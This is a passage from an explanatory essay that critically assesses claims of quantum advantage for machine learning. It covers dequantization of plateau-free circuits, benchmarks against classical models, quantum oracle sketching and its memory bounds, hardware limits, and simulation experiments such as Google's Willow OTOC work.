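A circuit can avoid the plateau if its structure keeps the traced-back measurement in a much smaller part of the space, but then a classical computer can ignore the rest. For example, if 1,000 qubits in a row go through five layers of gates between neighbors, the result of measuring one qubit depends on at most ten of them. If the input isn't entangled, a classical computer can calculate that result with 1,024 amplitudes instead of the full state's 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

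Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 families of circuits that other researchers had proved free of plateaus. They found a small subspace and a classical simulation method for each. When the input state is complicated, the method may first need measurements from a quantum computer. After that, all the training can happen on ordinary chips.

They present this as a pattern rather than a theorem. For some families of circuits, the simulation works only for most random angles and could become inaccurate as training changes the angles. A simulation that is efficient in theory may also be too slow in practice. They also construct an exception, using a problem from cryptography. *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (2024) proves that other exceptions exist by constructing an easy training task that contains a function that is hard for classical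 computers. Nobody would choose such circuits to learn from ordinary data. The review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) still expects the pattern to hold for natural families of circuits.

In later replies, researchers look for more realistic exceptions. Zoë Holmes, who co-wrote the original argument, helped design a puzzle in *Advantage for Discrete Variational Quantum Algorithms in Circuit Recompilation* (Kyriienko, Umeano and Holmes, 2025). The solver knows everything about a circuit except which of n particular gates are present. It guesses a combination, runs the guessed circuit backwards, and measures how close the qubits come to their starting state. Then it changes whichever single guess helps most.

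With ten hidden gates, this method solved all 50 test puzzles. It needs roughly n²/2 evaluations, or about 50 for ten gates, compared with an average of 512 for random guessing. If the same trend continued to 50 gates, the method would need about 1,200 evaluations and random guessing about 560 trillion. The advantage comes from choosing each measurement based on the last one, which a classical computer can't do when it works from a fixed set of earlier measurements. But Kyriienko and colleagues ran only small simulations, and they don't rule out a cleverer method that works from fixed measurements. The puzzle also has no obvious counterpart in machine learning.

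In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025), a Google team used models that generate strings of bits rather than a single average. The input determines how hard it is for an ordinary computer to generate a string, and an input of all zeros is the hardest. An ordinary computer can learn the circuit's gates from example strings, without barren plateaus, but generating new strings for the hardest input takes a quantum computer. The team demonstrated this with 68 qubits. For sizes that ordinary computers can't handle, they inferred the performance partly from an earlier 67-qubit experiment.

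This does separate training from use, and it is compatible with the argument of Cerezo and colleagues, who had mentioned classical training followed by quantum sampling as an opportunity. Its weakness is that the team designed the data distributions so that a quantum circuit would produce them, and there is no evidence that text, images or computer code have this form.

Classical training also makes it difficult to tell whether a model has learned anything useful. Raj, Mathur and Perdomo-Ortiz (2026), in *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization*, compared 13 quantum and classical generative models with up to 30 qubits. A common training method adjusts a circuit until the correlations between its output bits match those in the data. Models that matched the correlations equally well differed widely in how many valid strings they could generate that were not in the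 training data. In a constructed example, two distributions matched the target on every correlation used in training, but one covered all the valid strings and the other only 7%. Developers therefore have to sample from the trained circuit to judge it, which at useful sizes probably requires a quantum computer even though the training does not.

The latest reply, *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (Xie, Szpankowski and Grama, 2026), questions whether a circuit can be simulated classically just because it acts within a small subspace. A classical computer must also be able to find the subspace and work out how the gates act on it, and a small subspace guarantees neither. In one of the paper's examples, the state spreads over exponentially large subspaces but the gradients shrink only polynomially. Even so, classical computers can simulate every plateau-free example in the paper,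 and Xie and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. Whether all plateau-free circuits can be simulated classically is still open, but a proof that a circuit can be trained is no longer much of a reason to expect it to beat classical machine learning.

### What happened when researchers removed the entanglement

Some circuits might learn better than classical models even if a classical computer could simulate them. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) found 55 quantum machine learning papers with "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported that it didn't.

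They show how such a record could arise without dishonesty. Suppose quantum models average 55% accuracy and classical models average 65%. If each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum models and publishes only the best, the published quantum models average 74%.

To avoid this bias, they selected 12 influential quantum models by a partly random procedure and tested them on six kinds of classification task, with 160 datasets in total. They tuned the settings of both the quantum models and some standard classical ones. They simulated all the quantum circuits without noise, using at most 18 qubits. The classical models did best overall. The quantum models did particularly badly on the easiest task, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes, and they didn't catch up as the tasks became harder.

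Bowles and colleagues then removed the entangling gates, which leaves separate qubits that a laptop can simulate. Most models did about as well as before. The best quantum neural network, which places a circuit between classical layers, did just as well without them, so its circuit probably wasn't doing anything specifically quantum. A model that encodes the data repeatedly got worse, as did a quantum Boltzmann machine, to a lesser extent. Entanglement may have helped those two, but removing gates also makes a model less flexible, and a better design without entanglement might have made up for the loss.

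Newer benchmarks give similar results. *Matched but Not Better* (Siraj B, Habib and Ruban S, 2026) tested two quantum models on six medical datasets, such as records of heart disease and breast cancer. One was a quantum kernel method, which encodes two patients' data in circuits and uses the measured overlap between the resulting states as a similarity score. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random member of one class, such as patients with diabetes, above a random member of the other. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

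On average, the quantum kernel scored 0.006 below a classical method that differed only in its similarity score (95% confidence interval from 0.017 below to 0.004 above). No quantum model significantly beat any classical one. A version of the kernel without entanglement did just as well.

Those results assume that the overlaps are known exactly. When Siraj B and colleagues simulated noisy gates and only 1,024 runs per overlap, the score fell by 0.054, mostly because of the limited number of runs. The score fell much further, to between 0.48 and 0.59, when the quantum kernel was used without tuning how strongly the data rotate the qubits. A comparison with a badly tuned rival can therefore make either quantum or classical models look better.

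Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of quantum and classical models in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, including some that learn by trial and error. The quantum models were no better than the classical ones in overall accuracy, stability or training time, though they showed some promise at filtering out noise and avoiding false positives.

All these tests are small. The medical benchmark compressed each patient's record into four numbers, one per qubit, so it couldn't reveal an advantage that appears only with 100 qubits. But there is no sign of a trend toward an advantage as qubits are added. With quantum kernels, the overlaps between different inputs also tend to become exponentially small as the number of qubits grows, so measuring them takes more and more runs.

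### A language model on eight qubits

Language modeling is a harder test and is closer to current AI. In *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models*, Göğüş (2026) trained models with one to eight qubits. Most of the models predict the next character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Their memory of the preceding text is itself a quantum state, whereas many other "quantum language models" use a quantum circuit as one component of a classical network. Each character has its own operation that changes the state, and measuring the state gives the probabilities of the next character directly.

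The first version used only ordinary quantum gates, which are reversible. Two different memories therefore stay exactly as different whatever text follows, and the model can never discard information that is no longer useful. It did worse than a version trained to remember only the previous character. Göğüş then added an extra qubit that interacts with the memory and is reset at each step, which removes old information. This controlled form of decoherence made the memory useful, especially when the way information was erased depended on the character. Even then, the model never did better than a version that remembered only the last two characters.

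Such models are usually scored by their average surprise per character, measured in nats, and a lower score is better. The best quantum design, which used four qubits and 655,360 trainable parameters, had a mean score of 2.17, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about nine equally likely characters. A classical table that predicts each character from the previous three scored 1.51, equivalent to a choice among four or five.

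Göğüş claims no quantum speedup, since an ordinary computer can simulate all the models and did so throughout their training. The trained model also ran on IBM's 156-qubit Heron processor, where its memory states roughly matched the simulation for texts of up to 12 characters. This shows that a language model with a quantum memory can run on real hardware, but it gives no reason to expect a larger one to be competitive. In a separate test of recall, models with four or five qubits could store one pair of items and those with six or seven could store two, in line with Holevo's limit on how much information can be retrieved from n qubits.

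### Company claims about fine-tuning and energy

Companies have made stronger claims. In 2025, the quantum computing company IonQ reported on a hybrid system fine-tuned (trained a little further from an existing AI model) to decide whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. A classical language model processes the sentence, and a variational circuit helps classify it. IonQ reported accuracy up to 3.14% higher than that of classical classifiers of similar size.

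IonQ compared the circuits with small classifiers attached to the same language model, not with the best classical system for the task. "Up to" also means 3.14% was the best result among many settings, the kind of selection Bowles and colleagues warn about. IonQ tested the circuits in simulation, so ordinary computers could run the quantum part.

IonQ also projected that the hybrid system would save energy once its circuits exceeded about 46 qubits. A break-even point stated in qubits suggests that the comparison was with a classical computer simulating the same circuit. The energy needed for simulation does grow exponentially with the number of qubits, but a classical computer can tell whether a film review is favorable without simulating a quantum circuit. A claim about saving energy in AI should compare the quantum system with the equally accurate classical model that uses the least energy.

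In the same year, the Chinese company Origin Quantum announced that its 72-qubit computer had helped fine-tune a language model with a billion weights. It said the method trained 76% fewer parameters than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The language model itself didn't shrink. Origin's method also included a tensor network, a classical technique for compressing large tables of numbers, which alone might explain the reduction. A computer as noisy as Origin's can run only shallow circuits reliably, and classical programs can probably simulate those. The most informative test would be to replace the circuit with a classical layer of the same size. Bowles and colleagues did much the same on a small example of their best hybrid model, and the quantum and classical layers transformed the data in a similar way.

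### Machines of about 100 qubits

The hardware limits all of these projects. Quantinuum reported in November 2025 that its Helios computer had 98 trapped-ion qubits and an average error rate of 0.079% per two-qubit gate. At that rate, a circuit with 1,000 such gates runs without an error about 45% of the time, and a circuit with 10,000 does so only about once in 2,700 runs. IBM's Heron has more qubits, but its gates are less accurate.

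Large AI models have around a trillion weights. Describing the state of 98 qubits takes about 3 × 10²⁹ amplitudes, but training can adjust only the gates. If each weight needed one two-qubit gate, a single pass through a trillion-weight circuit would contain nearly 800 million errors. Each run would also return at most 98 bits, or about 12 characters of text.

In an error-correction experiment that Google published in 2025, 101 physical qubits stored one logical qubit, with an error of 0.143% per round of correction. Each enlargement of the code roughly halved the error, so larger codes should do much better. But at this size, the logical qubit failed about once every 700 rounds, which took less than a millisecond, and it stored information without computing anything. Hoefler and colleagues assumed a machine with 10,000 logical qubits. At 101 physical qubits each, those would take about a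 million physical qubits and would still be far too unreliable for a long computation.

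## Learning from a data stream with very little memory

Quantum search and quantum linear algebra could in theory save time, but slow gates and data loading use up most of the savings. A newer idea is that quantum computers could save memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can do two standard machine-learning tasks on a stream of data with exponentially less memory than a classical machine needs to do them equally well. This is the strongest result so far in favor of quantum machine learning, because the tasks are ordinary ones and the proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about the limits of classical computers.

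The first task is linear classification, which gives each feature a weight and sorts items by whether the weighted sum is positive or negative. For film reviews, the features might be words. The second is dimension reduction by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and describes each item by its position along that direction. In both tasks, the samples arrive one at a time, and the machine discards each one after updating its memory.

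### Turning samples into an oracle

Suppose the data are a table of N entries, each 0 or 1. Many quantum algorithms need a query that reverses the sign of the amplitude of every position whose entry is 1, like the check in Grover's algorithm. A QRAM could provide this, but it would have to hold the whole table. Zhao and colleagues' method, quantum oracle sketching, builds the query out of random samples:

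1. The quantum computer holds a superposition of all N positions. This takes log₂ N qubits, or 20 for a million entries.
2. A sample arrives, consisting of a random position and its entry. If the entry is 1, the computer rotates the complex amplitude of that position by a small angle, 180° × N/M, where M is the number of samples it plans to use. If the entry is 0, it does nothing.
3. It discards the sample and waits for the next one.
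4. After M samples, each position has come up about M/N times. The amplitudes of positions with entry 1 have turned by about 180°, which is the same as reversing their sign.

For example, with four entries and 4,000 samples, each rotation is 0.18°. A position whose entry is 1 comes up 1,000 times, give or take 27, so its amplitude turns by 180°, give or take 5°.

These random deviations don't ruin the superposition, because a rotation at one position doesn't affect the others and the deviations average out to zero. The remaining error depends on the square of the deviation, which for 5° is less than 1%. The error therefore shrinks as N/M, and one query with error ε takes on the order of N/ε samples. For random rotations in general, the error can be as large as N²/M, which would require so many samples that the advantage would disappear.

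An algorithm usually makes several queries, and each needs fresh samples. If there are Q queries and their errors add up to ε, each query may have an error of only ε/Q and so takes about NQ/ε samples. The total is on the order of

NQ²/ε

For a table with a million entries, ten queries and an error of 0.1, the number of samples is 10⁶ × 10² / 0.1, or a billion, before constant factors. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) includes the guarantee's constant factor of 2π², which raises the number to about 20 billion. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other way of building queries from random samples scales better.

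A classical computer could store this whole table in 125 kilobytes. It would typically see every entry within about 14 million samples, and could then answer any question about the table. The quantum computer saves memory here by using far more data.

The factor Q² also rules out algorithms that make many queries. Grover's algorithm needs about 800 queries to find one marked entry among a million, and those queries would take trillions of samples. A classical computer could wait for the marked entry to arrive, which takes about a million samples on average.

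### Why a small classical machine fails

To prove that classical machines need more memory, Zhao and colleagues consider noisy data in which each useful piece of information is scattered over blocks of about N samples. The machine has to remember something from one block and combine it with the next. If its memory holds S bits, it can carry at most S bits from each block to the next. A stream of M samples has about M/N blocks, so the machine can extract at most about SM/N bits in total. This has to be at least Q_C, the number of queries a classical algorithm would need if it could look up any entry it liked. Therefore

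MS ≥ Ω(N·Q_C)

where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". Memory and samples can substitute for each other, so a machine with half the memory needs at least twice the samples.

If the classical machine gets only the NQ² samples that the quantum computer uses for a fixed error, it needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For Grover search, Q_C and Q² are both about N, so the bound is trivial. But for some problems, such as a version of comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another, Q_C is almost as large as N while Q stays constant. A classical machine then needs memory almost proportional to N, while the number of qubits grows only as a power of log N.

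This doesn't conflict with the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem. As Aaronson explains, the theorem is about yes-or-no properties of random bits, whereas these lists have a hidden correlation that random lists almost never have.

Zhao and colleagues then turn this problem into machine-learning tasks. As with HHL, they use the fact that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a system of linear equations. They build datasets in which a new item's correct label depends on the hidden correlation, so a classical machine that could classify new items with little memory could also detect the correlation with little memory.

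The inequality above still allows a machine with too little memory to succeed by using more samples. Zhao and colleagues largely rule this out for data whose distribution keeps changing. The machine has to solve many independent problems at once before the data change. Its chance of getting them all right is tiny, so the number of samples it needs grows faster than any fixed power of N.

The proof would hold even if quantum computers were never exponentially faster than classical ones, so it is more secure than most claims of quantum advantage, including those for factoring. Its weakness is that the classical lower bound relies on specially built datasets, although the quantum algorithm works on any dataset that meets its conditions. Zhao and colleagues reply that a classical algorithm that works in general must also handle the hard cases. That is true, but a company that classifies film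 reviews only needs an algorithm that works on film reviews, and nobody has shown that these contain anything like the hidden correlation.

The same bound suggests that quantum computers could still have a memory advantage on some dequantized problems, such as recommendation, because the bound only requires a speedup greater than quadratic. The quartic gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues found for dense matrices is large enough. But if sketching a matrix takes about as many samples as sketching a table of the same size, a thousand queries to one of their hard matrices with a trillion entries would take at least 10¹⁸ samples.

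### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory savings on four public datasets: film reviews from IMDb, RNA measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 individual blood cells, posts from 20 newsgroups, and chemical compounds that might bind to a blood-clotting protein. They report that fewer than 60 logical qubits could perform the same tasks as classical memories 10,000 to 1,000,000 times larger.

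They didn't run or simulate the full quantum circuits, which are too large for ordinary computers. Instead, they calculated the exact solution that the quantum algorithm provably approaches if it has enough samples, and worked out how many qubits it would need. For classification, the memory is

2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4

where N is now the number of items, D the number of features and s the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data. The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and s = 50,000, this gives 56, made up of 55 logical qubits and one ordinary stored number.

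Zhao and colleagues measured the memory used by the classical methods by counting stored numbers. One group of methods keeps every nonzero entry of the data. Another processes the data as a stream and keeps only one weight per feature. Streaming methods can save memory with feature hashing, which randomly merges features into fewer buckets and learns one weight per bucket. This lowers accuracy because unrelated words share a weight. The researchers measured how many buckets were needed to match the quantum algorithm's accuracy.

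They also tried two cleverer streaming methods, which keep exact weights for the most important features. The better one raised accuracy on film reviews by up to 6.9 percentage points when memory was moderately limited, but by at most 0.2 points at the largest memory sizes. Every streaming method they tested still needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum algorithm on the reviews. They left methods designed for a particular dataset to future work.

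The classical memory needed is small in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. The comparison also counts one logical qubit as one stored number, and leaves out the hundreds or thousands of physical qubits that each logical qubit requires and the classical processors that correct their errors.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't limit samples or running time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical bounds imply an impractical number of samples for real datasets. In one of their examples, the signal that determines a label is so weak that measuring it takes on the order of 10⁸ repetitions. The classical streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes through the data. The quantum method may need far fewer repetitions in practice, since a label can be correct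 even if the estimate behind it is rough, but nobody has measured how many.

A collection of 50,000 reviews can supply billions of samples only if someone stores the reviews and replays them. The processor then needs less working memory, but the data take up as much storage as before. The advantage makes more sense for data that keep arriving and are impractical to store.

The qubit count also covers the prediction for a single new item, but each further prediction requires a fresh run with new samples. In their theoretical results, Zhao and colleagues avoid these repeated runs with a readout method called interferometric classical shadows. It combines many measurements into a compact classical model, which can then label any number of new items as long as each has few nonzero features. This improves on HHL, which usually yields only one summary number per solution. The method stays within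 Holevo's limit because the model retains only the information these predictions require.

### How long the stream would take

If a classical machine has enough memory for the whole table, its running time grows about as fast as the quantum computer's. Zhao and colleagues note that the classical machine may be faster in practice, because its gates are faster. The difference is likely to be very large. Suppose a table has 10¹² entries, and a quantum algorithm needs ten queries while a classical one needs 10¹¹. Ignoring constant factors, a classical machine given the same samples needs at least a billion bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, while the quantum computer's superposition takes only 40 qubits. But with an error of 0.1, sketching takes 10¹⁵ samples. At one 27-microsecond logical gate per sample, that would take more than 800 years, and each sample would need many gates. Zhao and colleagues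 point out that many of the rotations could happen in any order, so engineers might be able to run them in parallel, though they would probably need extra qubits.

The first author, Haimeng Zhao, writes in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. He adds that this would require a universe-scale dataset and a correspondingly long processing time.

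His more realistic example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data per hour and has to discard all but perhaps one in 100,000 events. The example fits because there is too much data to store. But one petabyte per hour is about 280 billion bytes per second, while a quantum computer with 27-microsecond gates performs about 37,000 gates per second. Such a computer would also have to discard nearly everything, unless the hardware became much faster or more parallel.

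*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what a machine would need to run the method. The quantum state has to last until the computation ends, including while the machine waits for data. The example with a billion samples would take at least seven and a half hours at one logical gate per sample, but the logical qubit in Google's 2025 experiment typically failed within a millisecond.

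A second obstacle is that the incoming samples have to control a computation that is already running, while most current quantum computers accept only complete programs submitted in advance. This obstacle looks easier to overcome than the first. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) mentions that a trapped-ion processor has already run a small quantum streaming algorithm.

To test the method with current tools, Markidis collected the samples on an ordinary computer and compiled them into a fixed circuit before running it. This loses the proven memory advantage, because the ordinary computer must store the circuit, and the circuit's description grows with the number of different positions sampled.

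The test used 32 artificial DNA sequences, eight mutated from each of four ancestors. The task was to find a relative of a given sequence by comparing how often each four-letter string occurs. With 8,192 samples, about half the number of such strings in the data, the method found a relative 99% of the time. It did so even though the pairwise similarities still contained errors, so some applications may need fewer samples than the worst-case formula implies. But Markidis calculated these results on an ordinary computer, without noise.

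The circuits were much less encouraging. For a smaller problem with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, the compiled circuit had about a million two-qubit gates. Merging all rotations of the same position reduced this to 398,000. At the error rate of Quantinuum's Helios, the reduced circuit would have about 300 errors per run. Markidis assumed that each qubit interacts only with its neighbors in a line. A better compiler and a few spare qubits could probably shorten the circuit considerably, but it would have to be hundreds of times shorter to run reliably on Helios.

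### When the memory advantage disappears

A quantum computer's memory advantage can depend heavily on the order in which data arrive. A typical example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the number of arrows from the first group to the second is as large as possible. If an adversary chooses the order of the arrows, a quantum computer can find a good approximation to that maximum with exponentially less memory than a classical one. Voronova explains that this advantage disappears if the arrows arrive in random order, because the first arrows are then a representative sample that a classical computer can use.

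Zhao and colleagues' lower bound doesn't require an adversary, but Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* that it applies to data arriving in blocks with a particular structure, so the samples aren't fully independent. They prove an exponential quantum memory advantage for data in a completely random order, with a proof first sketched by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their main example is Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, and another is to find a polynomial that passes through as many given sets of values as possible. Neither is a learning task. Whether classification has an exponential memory gap when the samples are fully independent still seems to be open.

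Answering questions from a quantum memory also uses it up. Suppose a machine receives a million bits, then sees a list of pairs of those bits and has to say whether the two bits agree in one pair, no matter which. Twenty qubits can store the bits as signs of amplitudes, and a suitable measurement then gives the answer for a random pair on the list. A classical machine needs on the order of 1,000 bits. But the measurement destroys the quantum state, whereas a classical memory can be read any number of times. Voronova proves that answering m such requests from stored data takes a number of qubits proportional to m, at least up to about the square root of the number of bits. A machine with a small quantum memory can keep answering only if new data keep arriving, so that it can rebuild the state between requests.

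Gülbahar applies the same idea to a network of sensors. The receiver has to estimate how often neighboring sensors disagree, but it gets the map of which sensors are neighbors only after it has deleted their readings. For N sensors, a quantum receiver needs a number of qubits proportional to log N, and a classical one needs at least about √N bits. If the classical receiver gets the map first, it can pick a few pairs at random and store only their readings, which also takes about log N bits. The quantum advantage in this example therefore depends entirely on the map arriving after the readings are deleted. Gülbahar doesn't claim any near-term gain from quantum hardware.

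### Is memory what limits large models?

Zhao and colleagues cite the "memory wall" in AI as a reason for their method. By one estimate they quote, large language models grew 410-fold every two years while memory capacity only doubled. Memory is a serious constraint. Training a model with a trillion weights by common methods takes about 16 terabytes, not counting intermediate results, so developers have to spread the model over many chips.

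But the memory on those chips mostly holds the weights, related numbers such as running averages of the gradients, and the intermediate results of each step. A quantum computer would have to replace these to help. The training data take up little of that memory because language-model training is already a streaming method, in which the chips process a batch of text, adjust the weights and move on. Twenty trillion words or word fragments, at four bytes each, take up 80 terabytes and fit on a few large hard drives.

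A language model's knowledge probably couldn't be stored in exponentially fewer qubits than bits. The model has to answer questions about a huge number of largely unrelated facts, without knowing in advance which ones users will ask about. A theorem of Ashwin Nayak, which strengthens Holevo's, shows that storing N independent bits so that any one of them can be recovered with 90% reliability takes more than N/2 qubits. Sketching can save so much memory because it extracts only a few properties of the whole dataset, such as its main direction of variation, so it can't store a billion separate facts in 30 qubits.

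Linear classifiers are also a poor guide to the memory needs of modern AI. In Zhao and colleagues' film-review test, every word is a separate feature, so the classifier needs very many weights. A modern language model converts a review into a few thousand numbers that capture much of its meaning. A linear classifier that uses those numbers needs only a few thousand weights, which take up tens of kilobytes, so a quantum computer could save little memory.

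The mathematics doesn't carry over directly to neural networks either. The best linear classifier solves a fixed system of linear equations, so the quantum algorithm can sketch the data and solve the system with relatively few queries. A neural network's features change during training, and each step depends on the weights from the previous steps. If a quantum version needed even one query per step, a run of 100,000 steps would multiply the number of samples by 10¹⁰, because the number of samples grows as Q², where Q is the number of queries.

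Haimeng Zhao acknowledges in Quantum Frontiers that the results don't imply any immediate use for large language models. He compares the present to the years before deep learning, when researchers relied on linear classifiers and careful statistics because they lacked the computing power for large-scale experiments, and he expects larger quantum computers to allow similar experimentation. That could happen, but early neural networks could be tested on the computers of their day, while nobody can yet run oracle sketching at a useful size. There are therefore no experimental results to suggest that a quantum counterpart of deep learning exists.

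## Quantum computers as a tool and data source for AI

The proposals so far would use quantum computers to run or train AI. An AI system on ordinary chips might also benefit by occasionally sending problems to quantum computers, or by learning from data that only quantum computers can produce. Spiropulu and Neven make the broadest case for combining the two technologies, which they expect to merge into "Quantum AI".

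### The argument from physics

Information has to be stored in matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform. Spiropulu and Neven infer that the most advanced AI systems will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. The most powerful operations known today are quantum. The two researchers predict that AI will have become Quantum AI by the time it turns 100, which would be 2056 counting from the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field.

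This argument doesn't account for speed. A fault-tolerant quantum computer could do any calculation that an AI chip does, but far more slowly, as Hoefler and colleagues' comparison showed. It would therefore make sense to use the quantum computer only for tasks where the quantum speedup outweighs this disadvantage, and to use ordinary chips for everything else.

Spiropulu and Neven define Quantum AI as AI "with access to quantum computational resources". This covers both an AI system that calls a quantum computer when one is useful and one whose intelligence runs on quantum hardware. Most of their examples support only the first kind. For example, they write that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. An AI model on ordinary chips could send the number to a quantum computer and wait for the answer, as a person could.

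Another of their examples is teamwork. Suppose two players who can't communicate each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1, and match in every other case. The best classical strategy wins 75% of the time, but players who share entangled qubits can win about 85%. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using such effects in bridge or in trading on distant stock exchanges. The players need a supply of entangled qubits but can do their thinking on any hardware. Only their claims about training costs and consciousness involve running the intelligence itself on a quantum computer.

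If quantum computers are just a tool, developers could build AGI on ordinary chips and connect it to a quantum computer later.

### Why simulation is the best-founded use

Suppose a chemist wants to know how the spins of 60 interacting nuclei change over time. Describing their joint state takes 2⁶⁰ amplitudes, which would fill about 18 million terabytes. A quantum computer needs only one qubit per nucleus, and a two-qubit gate can imitate the interaction between each of the 1,770 pairs of nuclei. The nuclei all interact at once, but the gates act one after another, so the computer divides the time into short steps and goes through every pair in each step. In the simplest version, halving the length of the steps roughly halves the error.

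Simulating quantum systems avoids two problems that undermined most of the machine-learning proposals, loading the data and reading out the results. The input is a short list of interaction strengths that loads quickly, and chemists often need only one average as output. The theoretical evidence for a speedup is of the same kind as for HHL, because a classical method that could efficiently simulate every quantum system could also efficiently simulate every quantum computer.

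But chemists often want a molecule's ground state, the state with the lowest energy, and finding it can be hard even for a quantum computer. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies finding a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower, as a more promising task. Cold surroundings bring a system to such a state. Quantum computers can simulate this cooling efficiently, but classical computers can't in general unless BPP = BQP. Spiropulu and Neven similarly argue that nature must have produced its systems efficiently, so a quantum computer should be able to simulate the process efficiently.

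That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ordinary computers would fail. The theoretical results concern the hardest systems, and most molecules may be much easier. Huang, Choi and colleagues list "typicality" as one property of an ideal quantum advantage, meaning that it should apply to a substantial fraction of the problems that occur naturally. Much of the dispute about chemistry is over whether a quantum advantage there would meet this standard.

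### Google's Willow experiment

The best experimental evidence comes from Willow, a Google processor with 103 working qubits. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025), in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, measured out-of-time-order correlators (OTOCs), which show how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The basic version has four steps:

1. Run a circuit of partly random gates on qubits that start at 0.
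2. Flip one qubit.
3. Run the circuit backwards.
4. Measure a different qubit some distance away, and repeat everything to get an average.

Because of the flip, the gates that the disturbance reaches no longer cancel, so the average depends on the details of the circuit. Otherwise, the backward run would undo the forward run and the measured qubit would always return to 0. In the second-order version, the computer goes through the first three steps twice, changing the sign of the measured qubit's amplitude for 1 in between.

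The second round makes the result much harder to calculate classically, because more of it comes from interference between different ways the disturbance can spread. On 40 qubits, the team could still compute exact values for comparison. Willow's first-order results had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact values, and a classical sampling method did equally well. For the interference part of the second-order result, the correlation was 0.97 for Willow and 0.59 for the classical method.

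The team then used 65 qubits. Willow took 2.1 hours per circuit, and they estimated that Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, would take 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. Nobody has directly checked Willow's 65-qubit answers by running the calculation on Frontier. The team inferred from smaller circuits that the correlation between Willow's answers and the true values was about 0.88 to 0.94. A second quantum computer of similar quality could check the answers, because the result is a definite number rather than the set of random samples that many earlier demonstrations produced.

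Scientific American reported that some peer reviewers urged caution because better classical algorithms had overturned many earlier claims of quantum advantage, including one that Google made in 2019. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) tried a compression method that had overturned some of those claims. With moderate computing resources, the method failed on circuits as small as 23 qubits.

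Lewis, Mele and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier problem. Their paper, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D*, gives the first classical algorithm proven to approximate first-order OTOCs efficiently when the qubits form a line. It doesn't apply to the second-order OTOCs that Willow measured on a two-dimensional grid, so the gap remained in November 2026. But nobody has proved that those OTOCs are hard for classical computers. Both papers also come from Google, and failed attempts by its competitors would be more convincing.

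### From random circuits to molecules

Spiropulu and Neven call the Willow calculation the first "AI-relevant" one in which a quantum computer outperformed supercomputers. The random circuits themselves have no practical use. To show how OTOCs might be useful, the Google team recovered one unknown gate setting in a 34-qubit circuit by adjusting it until Willow's results matched data from a classical simulation. The team describes the circuits as a toy model.

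In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (2025), Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues applied the same idea to real molecules. They measured OTOCs among the nuclear spins of toluene with a magnetic resonance spectrometer, then varied a simulated molecule until its OTOCs matched the measured ones. Using Willow for the simulation, they estimated the distance between two hydrogen atoms at 2.44 ± 0.04 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), compared with the accepted value of 2.46 ± 0.01. A classical simulation using the same part of the data was more precise, giving 2.45 ± 0.02.

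The goal is to measure larger molecules. Existing techniques of this kind can measure distances between carbon atoms only up to about 6 ångströms, and OTOCs might reach further. Spiropulu and Neven hope such measurements will reveal the shapes of proteins that are hard to study in other ways, such as those bound to cell membranes. Those shapes could then be used to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This could be valuable for biology, but it would improve a specialized model.

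### Learning from quantum states

Quantum computers could also help AI learn from experiments whose results are themselves quantum states. Suppose each run of an experiment produces n qubits in the same unknown state. A conventional laboratory measures the qubits after every run and stores the results. A quantum computer could keep the qubits from several runs in a quantum memory and measure them together. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) proves that for one such task the conventional laboratory needs on the order of 2ⁿ runs, while the quantum computer needs a constant number that doesn't grow with n.

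The advantage arises because measuring a spin along one axis, such as up–down, destroys the information about another, such as left–right. But a joint measurement on two copies can show whether they agree along both axes, without showing which way either one points. Over many pairs, the rate of agreement shows how strongly the state leans along each axis, though not in which direction. For n qubits, there are 4ⁿ possible combinations of measurements, and researchers can use the same joint data to answer questions about any of them.

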